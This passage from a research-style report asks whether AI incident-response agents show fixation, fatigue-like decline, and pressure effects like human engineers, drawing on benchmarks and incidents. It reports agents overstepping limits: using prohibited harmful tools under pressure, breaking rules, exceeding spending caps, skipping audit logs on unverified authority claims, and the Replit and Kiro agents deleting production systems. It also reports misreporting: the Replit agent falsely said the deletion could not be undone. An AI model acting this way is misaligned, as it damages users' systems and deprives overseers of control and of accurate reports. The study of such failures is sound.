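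The program around the model can also make it look fixated, by failing to fetch evidence against a wrong diagnosis. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) describes a shop whose shopping-cart service returned errors because it could not reach the inventory service. One agent followed a fixed procedure that never read the logs, and it named the cart service as the cause in its first round. Two agents that could choose their own queries found a refused connection in the logs and traced the fault to inventory.

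Simple experiments could separate these explanations:

| Possible explanation | A fresh copy gets the same evidence without the earlier diagnosis | The agent must keep investigating after its first diagnosis | A further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating its own statements as evidence | Accuracy improves | Little change | Present the earlier diagnosis as a colleague's guess |
| Stopping too early | Little change | Accuracy improves | Penalise wrong answers in training |
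| Missing or inert knowledge | Little change | Little change | Mention that failing disks can cause such errors |
| A restrictive program | Little change | Little change if it can't choose new queries | Put the same model in a different program |

Existing studies include partial versions of two of these tests. Riddell and colleagues also gave the models all the alerts at once and asked for an answer in a single pass. This often worked as well as or better than a step-by-step investigation. A model that answers in one pass has fewer earlier statements to stick to, so the result fits the first explanation. But small models also made many tool-use errors, which would explain equally well why the longer process did not help them.

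Jha and colleagues tried the last test in the table. They built an agent in which ordinary software selects what to examine next, while the model assesses one part of the system at a time from a limited set of evidence. When one assessment changes, the software prompts the model to reassess the neighbouring parts. With GPT-5.1, the score for finding the true causes in most runs rose from 11.4 to 88.6 percent.

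The same model could therefore recognise most of these causes, so missing knowledge can't explain most of its earlier failures. When the researchers removed the step that reopens earlier judgments, the score fell only to 82.9 percent, so a systematic search mattered much more for GPT-5.1 than the chance to revise. Revision mattered more for some weaker models, and raised the smallest one's score by 64 percent in relative terms. The ordinary agent had detailed instructions on how to investigate and more tools than the new one, so a lack of tools can't explain its lower score.

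The surrounding program matters in other work too. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, analysed 5,000 diagnoses by nine kinds of agent. Failed investigations drifted to unrelated services, left decisive evidence unused or repeated shallow queries. In one, the agent reached the faulty service but did not look at its measurements, went back to the symptom and blamed the service that showed it. The mix of errors was more alike for different models in the same program than for the same task in different programs. (Lu and colleagues also built a tool called DiagGuard to counter these errors.)

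Repetition is a less reliable sign of fixation in agents than in people. A medical resident who gives the same failed treatment three times is probably stuck on a diagnosis. Most of the repeated commands that Jha and colleagues examined came from agents resending a command that contained a mistake. Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of its successful investigations and 59 percent of its failed ones. An engineer who sees an agent repeating itself should first check whether its commands are working.

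### Would a human have kept more hypotheses open?

Clark and colleagues say that, unlike the greedy agents, a human engineer could form several hypotheses and investigate them at the same time until the real cause emerged. They did not test human engineers, so this is an expectation and not a result.

Rudolph's vagabonding residents considered more diagnoses than the other groups, but none of them cleared the blocked tube. Klein's fire commanders mostly took the first action that seemed workable. That also seems greedy, although their experience often made the action a good one.

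The claim fits teams of engineers better. The engineers at Etsy and in Maguire's example considered several hypotheses, but they worked in groups, where each person can pursue a different one. It would be fairer to compare one agent with one engineer, perhaps one who has just been paged at 3 a.m. Several agents could also split up the hypotheses, much as Google's AI Operator runs several investigations in parallel.

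Some evidence shows people getting better results than automated systems. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on live databases in which human database administrators safely repaired 93.4 percent of the problems, while the best automated system repaired 17.9 percent. The administrators were specialists working in their own field, and the figures do not show whether they considered several causes or recognised the right one at once.

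Researchers could settle this by giving individual engineers the same SREGym problems, tools and 30-minute limit, and asking them to think aloud. They could then count how many hypotheses each engineer tested, and how often engineers dropped a wrong diagnosis after seeing evidence against it. The problems with disturbances would be the most informative, because they include a plausible wrong answer.

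### Newer models

Clark and colleagues tested models that are no longer the newest, and better models may investigate more thoroughly. Fu and colleagues published results in October 2026 for ten agent configurations with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. Their benchmark has 20 problems in realistic business applications and gives each agent an hour. It restarts the repaired service or triggers the fault again to check that the repair lasts.

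The best configuration succeeded in 64.3 percent of its attempts. This rate isn't comparable with the repair rates in SREGym, because the problems are different and the checks are stricter. The failures included wrong diagnoses, incomplete repairs and repairs that caused new damage. Some repairs worked when the agent declared that it had finished but failed later. This might happen because the agent stops at the first sign of success, or because it understands only part of the fault. Fu and colleagues don't grade the diagnosis, so we can't tell from their success rate whether newer models are less prone to fixation.

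In *Exo* (November 2026), an agent practised on 21 SREGym failures and then diagnosed 20 new ones of the same types in other applications. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds, with about the same accuracy. During practice, it had built a tool that collects failing programs, unusual settings and suspicious log lines in one step, and it began each new diagnosis with that tool.

Gathering evidence this way could reduce fixation, because the agent sees several anomalies together before it writes down a cause. It could also increase fixation if the agent relies on its snapshot and looks no further. A fault outside the snapshot, such as a failing disk, would be a good test of which effect is stronger.

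## Do AI agents have anything like fatigue?

An AI agent has no need for sleep, no body clock, and no equivalent of the grogginess people feel after waking. Running a language model does not change its weights, the numbers set in training that determine its responses, so the thousandth request of a night goes to the same model as the first. An agent that has just spent six hours on one outage can also start the next in a new session, without the history of the previous one.

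Within a single session, AI agents can perform worse as an investigation goes on. Every log search and command adds text to the context, and the model's context window limits how much it can take in at once. The largest windows hold about a million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Performance may fall well before the window is full, a problem researchers call context rot.

### Compounding errors

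Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones even if their accuracy on each step stays constant. If an agent gets each step right with probability r, and every step must be right, it completes a task of H steps with probability r^H. With r = 0.95, that is 77 percent for 5 steps and 36 percent for 20. A rested engineer with the same error rate would have the same success rates. Something like fatigue would have to lower r during the run.

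*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether nine models became less accurate over long chains of simple operations, such as updating account balances. Accuracy per step averaged 0.58 in the first third of a long run and 0.44 in the last third. But an agent that gets a balance wrong at step 5 will probably report wrong balances afterwards, even if it does every later sum correctly. To distinguish fatigue from carried-over mistakes, researchers would have to correct the first error and see whether the agent then did as well as it had at the start.

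When Mittal also shortened the history that the models could see, their success fell more steeply with the number of steps, so the amount of text was not the main problem in these tasks. The models were small or old, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents. Mittal's projections for longer tasks are also doubtful, because the formula gives about 2 percent for eight steps with the average r of 0.61, whereas the paper gives 42 percent.

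### Evidence lost among normal readings

A case in *Towards In-Depth Root Cause Localization for Microservices with Multi-Agent Recursion-of-Thought* shows how an agent can have the decisive evidence and still miss the cause. In this recorded failure, the network was losing data on its way to one copy of an online shop's recommendation service. The trace of a single request, which lists every call between services and how long it took, showed that the call to this service lasted 48.2 seconds. The service itself recorded only 2 milliseconds of work, which points to the network as the source of the delay.

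The agent had both figures, but it ranked the product catalogue first and the faulty copy seventh. It had queried logs and measurements for all nine services in the trace. The catalogue appeared in the trace eight times, so it produced three times as many results as the recommendation service. The catalogue's results were normal, but they took up much more of the context.

The same study, from May 2026, sorted 100 failed diagnoses by a simple agent that worked through one step at a time:

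| What went wrong | Failures | Resemblance to fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met evidence of the true cause but left it out of its answer | 8 | Close |
| The agent listed the true cause but ranked it too low | 35 | Possible |
| The agent stopped before it reached the true cause | 57 | Weak |

The eight cases in which the agent lost the cause are the most like fatigue, because a tired responder also forgets what she saw an hour ago. The 35 low rankings would resemble fatigue if the agent had judged the evidence better earlier in the run. The study does not test this, and agents also misjudge evidence for reasons unrelated to the length of the run. For example, *Cloud-OpsBench* describes how an agent can test a connection on the wrong port and then treat the resulting error as a symptom of the outage.

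An agent that stops early may have used very little of its context, so stopping early is usually closer to the anchoring described in the last section. A further experiment in the May study supports this. The researchers made the model Qwen-plus investigate for a fixed number of rounds, even if it already had an answer. Accuracy rose steadily with more rounds. If the agent had been wearing out, accuracy would have fallen at some point. Over the range they tested, the extra evidence helped more than the longer context hurt.

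At most 43 of the 100 failures therefore look like fatigue, and probably fewer. The researchers were also building a tool to fix these problems, which gave them some incentive to sort the failures this way.

### Giving up

Some agents stop early because of a long context. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four open models hard research questions and up to 100 turns to search for the answers. As the runs grew longer, the models more often reported that they could not find an answer, or gave a wrong one while expressing doubt. On one set of questions, 58 percent of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these ways, long before its context window was full. Such endings were common even among failed runs on questions the same model usually answered correctly.

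Whether a model gives up seems to depend on its failed attempts as well as the length of the run. Models gave up more often when more of their steps had led nowhere, even among runs of similar length. They also gave up more often in longer runs than in shorter ones with a similar share of wasted steps. In a person, this would look more like discouragement than lack of sleep.

Telling GLM-4.7 to keep searching reduced these endings only from 58.2 to 57.8 percent. When the model instead summarised its work at intervals and continued from the summary, these endings fell to 1.4 percent and its accuracy rose from 34 to 49 percent. But 42 percent of the runs then ended without an answer, mostly because the model ran out of turns. During an outage, an agent that gives up after ten minutes and calls an engineer could be more useful than one that searches for another hour.

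Shortening the context helped in these searches but hurt in Mittal's tasks, probably because a searcher can forget most dead ends, while someone keeping a running balance needs every earlier step. In an outage investigation, an agent can safely lose hundreds of normal readings but needs to keep the time the errors began.

Older agents also did worse in long sessions. The review *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes 2025 research in which web agents completed 40 to 50 percent of short tasks, but fewer than 10 percent when the same tasks came within a long history. They failed mostly by losing track of the goal and getting stuck in loops. In other 2025 research, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated commands that had already failed.

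### What summaries leave out

When a context window is nearly full, the program running the agent usually has the model summarise its work so far, then replaces the full record with that summary and continues. Developers call this compaction, and it can remove evidence along with clutter.

*KVMem* (2026) argues that no summary is completely safe, because two different histories can produce the same summary if it is shorter than the original. Suppose the errors began a minute before a release in one history and a minute after it in the other. The summary "Errors appeared around the time of the release" fits both. If the agent later needs to know which came first, it can't tell from the summary, and it could not have predicted that this detail would matter.

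Summaries lose specific numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, according to *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), and a diagnosis often needs those details. Longer sessions probably lose a larger share of them, because *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) found that summary length hardly depends on how much text is summarized. If a model always writes about 2,000 tokens, its summary is a tenth as long as a 20,000-token investigation but only a hundredth as long as a 200,000-token one.

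*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) includes the experiment most relevant to outages, which tested whether repeated summaries kept an agent's instructions. Agents rebuilt existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no imitation by wrapping the original. The prompt for each summary asked the model to keep important constraints, but the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that dropped out rarely came back. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

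The researchers found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions. Summaries dropped only 6 percent of users' instructions about what to build, but 37 percent of instructions about what to leave alone. Suppose an incident lead tells an agent at the start not to restart the payments database, because a colleague is recovering data from it. Nothing in the logs would reveal this instruction if a summary dropped it. (Some agents did break the rules in the rebuilding tasks, but they started before the first summary, so lost rules can't explain why they began.)

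Summarising did much less harm to the work itself. How early and often Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 summarised made no measurable difference to their scores. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on a test of reproducing research when it summarised every 160,000 tokens, and about 0.60 when it waited until 260,000 or more. Salle and colleagues think summarising does less harm in such tests because the agent's work stays on disk, where it can read it again. Summarising is riskier during an outage, because although an agent can usually query old measurements again, it can't rerun a command to see how a server looked before the restart.

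Losses are still large when the history is compressed more drastically. *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026) had models cut the history of search, coding and office tasks to a tenth of its length. Agents that continued from these summaries succeeded in 46.0 to 68.5 percent of cases, depending on which model had written the summaries.

### How far has the decline shrunk?

Models have most clearly improved at finding a passage in a very long text. In one standard test, the model must reproduce a particular one of eight very similar items hidden in a long conversation. The scores below for older models come from AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*, which relays Anthropic's figures, and the others come from OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

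| Model | Length of text (tokens) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 million | 18.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

The lengths differ slightly, so small gaps between the two groups mean little. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 18 points lower on the longest texts than on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, while GPT-6 Astra scored less than 4 points lower.

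Tasks that require a model to connect many passages still get harder as the input gets longer. In GraphWalks, a model reads a long list of links between points and works out which points it can reach by following them, much as an engineer traces which services depend on a broken one. According to Agentpedia, which cites results Anthropic published in June 2026, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million. Claude Opus 4.8's fell further, from 85.9 to 68.1.

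Neither test is much like an investigation, because the model is told what to look for. In an investigation, an agent has to notice that a reading matters before anyone asks about it. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* comes closer, testing recent models such as GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 on 90 recorded failures. One method, which gave the model a prepared package of evidence and asked for a diagnosis in a single call, named the right cause first in about 65 percent of cases on average. Codex, which investigated over many steps, reached about 77 percent. The longer investigation therefore gained more from choosing its own evidence than it lost through a growing context. However, these were single faults with recorded data, and the paper does not follow an agent through a day-long outage.

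Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as staying focused "across millions of tokens", which would cover most outages, but gives no score for this. The decline seems small for current models in an ordinary investigation, but is more likely to matter in an outage long enough to need several summaries.

### Rest and restarts

A tired engineer and an agent in a long session can make similar mistakes, but a team would have to manage them very differently:

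| | Tired engineer | Agent in a long session |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | Depends on sleep, hours awake and time of day | Depends on how much text has built up and what it contains, so it can begin within minutes |
| Warning signs | Sleepiness and slow reactions | A nearly full context, repeated commands and admissions of doubt, but often none when a summary drops a fact |
| Recovery | Up to half an hour for most sleep inertia, otherwise a night's sleep or more | Seconds, with a restart |
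| What recovery costs | Time away from the outage | Anything the agent did not save |
| Who else is affected | Colleagues who work the same hours | Other sessions with the same model, program or settings |

Restarting an agent clears its context, but it also discards what the agent has learned about the outage. Whether a restart is worthwhile depends on how far the agent's performance has fallen. Suppose the agent needs 20 more steps, a restarted one would need 10 extra to recover lost facts, and every step must be right. If a fresh agent gets 95 percent of steps right, it succeeds with probability 0.95^30, or 21 percent. If the old session's accuracy has fallen to 85 percent per step, its chance is 0.85^20, or 4 percent, so a restart is much better. If its accuracy has fallen only to 94 percent, its chance is 29 percent and it should continue. The two options are equally likely to succeed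 when the old session's accuracy is about 92.6 percent per step.

These percentages are too low because real agents can recover from mistakes, but newer models do seem to need fewer restarts. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up work too early as its context filled, which the company's engineers called "context anxiety". Summaries did not fix this, so the engineers restarted the agent with a note on the state of the work and the next steps. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not wrap up early, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the restarts as "dead weight" for that model.

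Handoff notes can pass on a wrong diagnosis. If a fixated agent writes "the cause is low memory; raise the limit next", its replacement may start with the same mistake. A note that the database accepts connections but the program can't log in would give the replacement a better chance of suspecting the password. In this respect, a restart is more like handing over to a colleague than like sleeping, because an engineer who sleeps still remembers most of what she knew, including the diagnosis she favoured.

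Better storage reduces how much an agent loses in a restart. Anthropic's system keeps a complete log of the session outside the model's context, and the agent can reread any part of it. If the program around the model crashes, a new copy can resume from the last entry. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra a similar option in Codex, with notes that carry over and a searchable record of earlier contexts. But stored records help only if the agent searches them when it needs to. When Salle and colleagues saved the full history to a file that the agent could open, the agent did no better than with ordinary summaries.

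### When many sessions get worse at once

A company might run several copies of an agent so that one catches what another misses. Suppose each copy misses the cause in 20 percent of outages. If their errors are independent, all three of three copies miss it in 0.8 percent of outages (0.2³). If half of each copy's misses come from a weakness that all three share, they all miss it in about 10 percent. But copies do not always fail together, and Gemini 3 Flash often solved a problem in one run and got it wrong in another.

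Engineers' fatigue is correlated too, because everyone in one time zone is at a low point in alertness before dawn. A company can then call someone on another continent. The equivalent for agents would be switching to a different model, preferably in a different program, since Lu and colleagues found that agents built on the same program made a similar mix of errors even with different models.

A change to the service can also make many sessions worse at once, and users may mistake this for a model wearing out. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained that its work was deteriorating. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

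- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long waits made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. From then on, the program deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, which made the agent seem "forgetful and repetitive". Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
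- On 16 April, it told the model to write shorter messages. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Unlike human fatigue, which a break relieves, the bug made an agent worse after a break. If an engineer left a session open while she watched a repair for an hour, she could have returned to an agent that had lost its reasons for the repair. The model's weights had not changed, and companies that used the model directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

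None of the three causes was a rate limit or a switch to a weaker model during heavy demand, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. A rate limit, which caps how many requests a customer can send in a given time, would slow or stop an agent without making its reasoning worse. OpenAI warns that safety checks on GPT-6 Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work, so they might stall an agent investigating a suspected attack.

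An engineer who suspects an agent is getting worse can give a saved test problem to a fresh session. If it does worse than fresh sessions used to, the service has probably changed. If only the long session does worse, its context is the more likely cause. This check could have exposed Claude Code's lower reasoning setting, but it would have missed the bug, which appeared only in sessions left idle.

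## Do time limits and insistent people change what an AI agent does?

Two fresh sessions with the same model can handle the same outage differently if one has less time or if someone has told it that the chief executive is waiting. A real time limit restricts what an agent can do even if nobody has told it about the limit, while stated urgency only adds text to its context.

### Real limits and stated urgency

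The program that runs an agent can limit how long the agent runs (a timeout), how many actions it takes (a step limit) or how much text the model processes (a token budget). On Fu and colleagues' repair benchmark, an average attempt took 68 steps and 4 million tokens, so a limit of 34 steps would stop it halfway. An agent that doesn't know about a limit works as it would without one until the program cuts it off, which could happen after the agent has stopped a server but before restarting it.

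If the agent can see the limit, it may plan around it. Suppose it has 20 steps left but would need 12 to check the backups and 10 to make the repair, so it can't do both. If its instructions and training favour finishing the task, it will probably skip the check. We don't need to assume it feels stress to explain that.

Stated urgency could also change an agent's behavior without causing stress. If an engineer writes that the outage now costs $1,000 a minute, that information may make a riskier repair the better choice. "Act now, this is critical" contains no such information, but it could still affect the agent because, in the human writing that models learn from, urgent requests often come before quick action. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, separate urgent wording from the pressure that builds up as an agent runs out of permitted options, and say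 that this pressure is not a psychological state of the model.

A time limit may have little effect on an AI agent unless the agent is reminded to hurry. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), negotiating agents coped well with a limit on the number of turns, but poorly with a time limit mentioned only at the start. A brief reminder at every turn to act with urgency worked better than a numeric countdown. A language model has no built-in clock and may not change its strategy in response to a number of seconds, even though most engineers would find the countdown more informative.

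*Late but Valuable* (2026) shows that a real deadline can cancel the benefit of reasoning. A model gave 1,200 accept-or-reject answers in a fast mode and 1,200 in a mode that let it reason first. With reasoning, it accepted 231 times instead of 112, and the answers with the longest reasoning brought the largest gains. But only about 45 of the 231 acceptances arrived within a deadline of 2.1 seconds, compared with 110 of the 112 fast ones. Few outages need an answer within two seconds, but a diagnosis is also useless if it arrives after the timeout.

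A heavy workload also leaves less time for each fault. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), an agent running Kimi K2.5 handled 16.7 percent of faults from start to finish when a run contained five, 6.7 percent when it contained ten, and none when it contained about 60. The first two figures represent only about 5 faults out of 30 and 4 out of 60, so the drop could be chance. The agent's score for grouping related alerts fell much less, from 0.80 to 0.69, which suggests the load mainly affected repair. But every fault in the shorter runs stayed open until the end, so the agent also had more time to fix each one.

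### PropensityBench

The largest experiment on stated pressure is *PropensityBench*, by Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025). It tested 12 models in 979 scenarios in areas such as cybersecurity. In each scenario, the agent had a safe tool and a harmful one for its task. Its instructions prohibited the harmful tool by name and explained the damage it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and the agent learned that the fault was in the system behind the tool, not in how the agent had used it. An engineer is in a similar position when the approved way to make a change is down and only break-glass access still works.

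The researchers then sent up to 12 messages of increasing pressure. In the time-pressure version, deadlines shrank from months to less than an hour and the stated cost of delay rose. Other versions used pressures such as financial losses, scarce resources or threats to replace the agent. The early messages came from automated systems and the last ones from senior executives. On average, models used the harmful tool in 18.6 percent of scenarios without pressure and in 46.9 percent by the last message. All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, not just deadlines.

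But the pressured runs also gave the agent many more chances to use the harmful tool. A run without pressure had one round of up to 12 turns, while a pressured run had up to 13 such rounds. If a model had a 4.7 percent chance of using the harmful tool in every round, its chance of doing so at least once in 13 rounds would be 1 − 0.953^13, or 47 percent, even if the messages had no effect. The last column of this table uses the same formula to calculate the highest rate that repetition alone could produce for five of the models. The rate would be lower if the chance of using the tool varied between scenarios.

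| Model | Harmful tool, no pressure | Harmful tool, all pressure messages | Most that repetition alone could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 47% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 39% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | over 99% |

Repetition could therefore explain the whole increase in four of these models, but not in Gemini 2.0 Flash. Either the messages or the growing record of failed attempts in its context made that model more likely to use the harmful tool as the run went on.

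Sehwag and colleagues also found that more than 90 percent of GPT-4o's harmful calls came immediately after a pressure message. This may partly reflect when the messages were sent. GPT-4o gave up on the task more often than any other model, and each time it did, the next message arrived, so many of its new chances to use the tool came just after a message. Sending 12 neutral reminders to a comparison group would show how much the content of the messages mattered.

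The study also found that when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but kept the warnings, the average rate rose from 46.9 to 64.2 percent. For o4-mini it rose from 15.8 to 59.3 percent. This finding doesn't depend on the number of rounds. In one scenario, a tool that forcibly gained extra privileges was given a name that sounded like an ordinary setting for reading logs. This is worrying for outage work, because the name of a production command often gives no hint of the damage it can do.

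### Urgency alone and rule-breaking without pressure

Jiang and Tang compared tasks with low and high pressure. GPT-4o followed 71 percent of the rules under low pressure and 55 percent under high pressure, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 47 percent. Under high pressure, GPT-4o reached its goal more often and Gemini less often. In one example, a user had to be in Tokyo by 9 a.m. and a rule prohibited air travel. The agent found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, so it chose to book a flight "as an exception". It refused when the same conflict was presented without urgent wording.

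Apart from examples like this one, the comparison doesn't isolate urgency, because the high-pressure tasks also put the user's goal in direct conflict with the rules. The researchers tried to separate urgency from this conflict by keeping urgent messages and repeated failures away from the part of the agent that made the plan. Gemini's drop shrank from 22 to 13 percentage points, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 17 to 15, so most of GPT-4o's rule-breaking seems to have had another cause.

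*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested urgency more directly and found no clear effect. Its benchmark includes infrastructure operations, and 43 of its cases withhold a record that the agent needs before it can justify acting. Three agents acted anyway in about half of these cases. Adding a general statement of urgency did not clearly change that rate for any of them, though 43 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

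Demands from a manager also had an uncertain effect in *EAIR* (2026), in which teams of agents paid compensation to simulated customers under a spending cap. Payments that individual agents were allowed to make together exceeded the cap in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure to meet targets, and in 26 of 30 under strong pressure, which included warnings from a manager. That difference could easily be chance. Teams met their service targets 7.3 percent of the time in both conditions, so the extra spending did not improve service.

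Agents also break rules when nobody is pressing them, and this may be the more important result. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested eight models in simulated economies and found violation rates of 10.1 to 29.5 percent when nobody asked for a violation. When a user asked for one or another character pressed for one, the rates of GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 did not rise, but those of most of the other models did. In one comparison, every model refused a direct request to exceed a cap, but several exceeded it when they had only a target for returns. A direct request to break a rule may be easier to recognise as improper than a goal that makes breaking it convenient.

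Coding agents also overstep their instructions on everyday tasks. In one example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four popular tools deleted an old settings file that nobody had asked them to remove. So if an agent deletes something during an outage, we can't assume the urgency caused it.

None of these experiments had agents repair a broken service while only the pressure varied. Researchers could do this with SREGym by giving agents either 10 or 30 minutes and sending them an urgent message, a neutral message of the same length, or no message. Comparing the agents' checks and repairs across the six combinations would separate the effect of the time limit from that of the wording.

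### Escalation of commitment

Researchers have also given language models Barry Staw's investment test, in which people put more money into a failing programme if they had chosen it themselves. For *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) ran 6,500 trials with OpenAI's o4-mini. In the version closest to Staw's, the model split $20 million between two divisions of a company, one of which had already received an investment.

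| Who made the first choice | Average given to that division after bad results | Average after good results |
|---|---|---|
| The model | $4.65 million | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | $5.18 million | $14.19 million |

When the model had made the first choice, the researchers also told it that senior managers were watching closely and that its job depended on sound judgment. It still moved most of the money away from a failing division, so this kind of organisational pressure was not enough to cause escalation.

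In a second study, the model advised an executive who had made the first choice. After bad results, it never supported reinvesting in the same division in 500 trials. But it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 percent of trials, so it may have tended not to endorse any plan.

Barkett and colleagues found much more escalation when two copies of the model discussed the decision. After bad results, the copies reinvested in the failing division in 46.2 percent of trials when one was in charge and the other advised it, and in 99.2 percent when they decided as equals. If this result is right, it would be a reason not to let several agents choose a repair by consensus. However, the paper's numbers conflict: its reported counts imply about 182 expected escalations in each group if hierarchy made no difference, but it gives about 68. Someone should repeat the study before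 a company relies on it.

In the last study, which applied the strongest pressure, the model played a finance executive who had championed a declining division for more than 20 years. His stock options depended on the division, his job and reputation were at risk, and he was going through a divorce and had a child's college tuition to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69 percent of a $50 million budget.

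The budget, the role and the history all differed from those in the single decisions, and no group of trials had the same case without the pressure. Comparing the two therefore can't show that pressure turns a rational model into one that escalates. The study's baseline was an even split instead. The stock options also gave the executive a financial reason to favour the division, so the model may have been accurately playing a self-interested character.

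An agent in an outage has usually made the failed repairs itself, over many steps, and the record of them fills its context. The investment studies do not test this situation. To test whether the time already spent would make an agent persist with a three-hour rebuild, researchers could give two agents the same half-finished repair, tell only one of them that it did the work, and offer both a faster alternative.

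### Deference to insistent people

Users who keep telling an agent that it is wrong may put pressure on it much as executives do when they press engineers for a quick fix. Many models tend to abandon their own earlier answer to agree with a user, which researchers call sycophancy. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (Wang, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace task with recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each model played a senior associate at an audit firm and estimated a figure in a client's accounts. Someone then objected, without giving a reason, that the estimate was too high or too low. A comparison group received only a polite request to confirm or revise the estimate.

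An objection from the auditor's superior shifted the average estimate in 9 of 12 model settings. Objections from a colleague of equal rank and from a reviewer at another firm each did so in 7. The finance chief of the company under audit, who had an interest in the answer, had much less influence. On a scale from the client's figure (0) to the audit team's expectation (100), the superior's objection moved Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimate by about 24 points more than the polite request did, but it had no clear effect on GPT-6 Astra's.

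The GPT-6 models and Claude Opus 5.5 almost never moved towards the less cautious figure, no matter who objected. If the same pattern held in outages, such an agent might drop a risky repair when a manager objected to it, but would not make a careful repair riskier because a manager called it too slow. However, the agents in this experiment had no tools and could not damage anything, so they might behave differently with a live system.

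Claims of authority had a stronger effect on older models. In *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), messages that claimed permission from an executive lowered agents' compliance with rules by nearly 49 percent on average, more than any other kind of pressure tested. Some agents skipped audit logs or bypassed a login check. A chief executive may have the right to waive some rules, but an agent shouldn't act on a claimed override without a way to verify who made it. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) also found that agents in a lower-status role complied more with unsafe requests.

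Insistence can also make agents less likely to act. Lin and colleagues reran their 43 cases with a requester who said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. Two of the agents acted in 23 cases without this assurance and in 6 with it. The third acted in 20 without it and 10 with it. An agent may become more cautious when a statement conflicts with what it can see, whereas an engineer might accept the same assurance from an executive.

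An agent under pressure differs from an engineer pressed by an executive most clearly in its motives. An engineer may choose a quick repair because she fears for her job and will meet the same executive next week, whereas an agent has no career or reputation to protect. Wang tested this difference by having the superior mention that the auditor was the front runner for promotion. The models then revised their estimates less than they did after a remark of similar length about a meeting, and they described the hint as a threat to their independence.

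Wang infers that an objection can influence an agent only if the agent treats it as information, because the agent has nothing to gain or lose. But a model could also learn during training to agree with objections that contain no information, if human raters preferred answers that agreed with them. Neither explanation involves fear, so reassuring an agent that nobody will blame it may do little good. Requiring new evidence before it changes a diagnosis could help.

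### The Replit and Amazon incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's account that the agent deleted a live database although he had told it not to change any code without permission. Tom's Hardware reports that he had grown frustrated with the agent over the previous days and had made it write an apology. Despite his frustration, his instruction was to stop making changes, not to hurry.

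When Lemkin questioned the agent afterwards, it replied that it had "panicked", among other things, according to SFist (2025). People often write that they panicked when they apologise for an accident, so a model trained on human writing is likely to answer an accusation that way whether or not anything like panic came before. The agent's account was also unreliable on a checkable point. It told Lemkin that nobody could undo the deletion, but The Stack found that Replit's documentation describes a rollback that includes database changes. The messages and tool results in the agent's context just before the deletion would be much better evidence of what led to it.

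The Amazon case was closer to outage work. In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers used. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters summarised. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, Amazon said the event affected only a cost-management service in one region of mainland China. Amazon blamed an engineer's "broader permissions than expected" and said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It has since required peer review for access to production.

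Both explanations can be true, since the agent chose a destructive action and its permissions allowed it. Neither includes a deadline or an impatient manager. In a later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers said that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to handle each day. That pressure might make people more willing to let an agent work alone, but nobody has shown that it did in this case.

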